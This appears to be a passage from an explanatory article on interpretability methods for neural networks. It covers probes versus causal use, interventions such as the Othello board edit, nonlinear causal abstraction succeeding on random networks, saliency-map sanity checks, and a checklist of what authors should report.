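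A probe's direction can also mix features that the network uses with features that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates the two with sparse autoencoders. Removing features that both the probe and the model used changed the model's output much more than removing the same number of random features. Removing features that only the probe used changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

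### Altering a property instead of removing it

Removing a unit can fail to reveal its effect when another unit holds the same information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which an input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit permanently to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other still copies X. But setting A to 1 when X is 0 makes the output 1 instead of 0, which shows that A has an effect.

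*Representation in large language models* describes a larger experiment of this kind by Nanda and colleagues, on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe could read from its embeddings whether each square was empty or held one of the current player's pieces or the opponent's. When the researchers added a vector that changed a square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is stronger evidence of use than a general loss of accuracy, because the new predictions were those expected if the network were using the altered board.

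Altering the input can show whether the probe tracks the right property. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the example of a probe for the position of the object a robot should pick up. If that object was always a red mug in the training data, the probe may have learned only to locate red mugs. The researcher can change the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl" and check whether the same probe, without retraining, gives the bowl's position. In a further test, the researcher moves the embedding along the probe's direction until the probe outputs the new value, then measures how close the result is to what actually changing the input would produce.

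### Interventions that succeed on random networks

Interventions can produce false discoveries too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies causal abstraction, which tests whether a network's internal steps correspond to those of a simple algorithm. One task is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm first works out whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

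To look for an algorithm's intermediate step in a network, such as identifying the giver in a sentence, researchers run two sentences through the network and apply an invertible function φ to both embeddings. They copy some of the resulting numbers from one sentence to the other, undo φ, and run the rest of the network. If the copied numbers encode who the giver is, the network should output the same name as the algorithm does after the same swap. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two names match. Researchers learn φ from examples, and most studies restrict it to linear functions.

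Sutter and colleagues allowed φ to be nonlinear. With a sufficiently flexible φ, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models of several sizes with random weights. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, can't do the task even after training. On a simpler task, using a small network with random weights, accuracy with the most flexible φ was over 80%.

A random network still gives different sentences different embeddings, and for each possible answer, some embedding usually makes the network output that answer. A flexible φ can learn to connect the sentences' embeddings to the ones that produce the answers, and so perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under conditions like these, a suitable φ exists for any algorithm that solves the task. Their theorem assumes that the network solves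 the task too, so the evidence for random networks comes from the experiments.

Two results suggested a problem with the flexible φ. It failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data, and it succeeded throughout the training of the 410-million-parameter model, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of a linear φ followed the model's progress more closely but was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so a linear φ can apparently perform part of the task itself too.

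Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear φ if there is reason to think the network encodes the property linearly, but they know of no general rule for choosing how flexible φ should be. Running the same intervention on untrained networks would at least show how much φ can achieve by itself. If the intervention succeeds equally often with random weights, its success is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

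### The earlier case of saliency maps

Researchers working on images had already run into this problem. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output. Maps made with two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when no trained weights were left. Maps made with two others, plain gradients and GradCAM, changed as they should.

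The maps that survived looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without training. Someone who saw a bird's outline on such a map might well conclude that the network had recognised the bird. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes in a handwritten digit, which would have looked sensible to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

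Later work showed that the result of such a check depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network but not for a random one. With a single object, any method that finds outlines will highlight the right thing. Probing has the same difficulty when all the verbs in a sentence share a tense, so the test data should include cases in which a trained network and a random one ought to give different results.

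### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which only has to suggest hypotheses. For anything stronger, authors should report the following, and reviewers should ask for whatever is missing:

- the exact claim, and whether it is about what a probe can read, what training added or what the network uses
- the layer, position and type of probe, and which data the authors used to choose them
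- how well a probe on the same embeddings predicts the answer to the network's own task
- results on minimal pairs, and the score of a classifier that sees only surface features of the input
- scores for the token embeddings and for several untrained networks (at least 19 for a p-value of 0.05), with the same tuning for each network and a note of which weights are random
- the size of the gain with an interval around it, and the number of separate training runs
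- for a claim about a particular objective, the score after training the same architecture on another one
- for a claim about use, the score of a refitted probe after the removal, and the effect of removing equally many random directions
- for an intervention that relies on a learned function, its success on untrained networks and on new kinds of input
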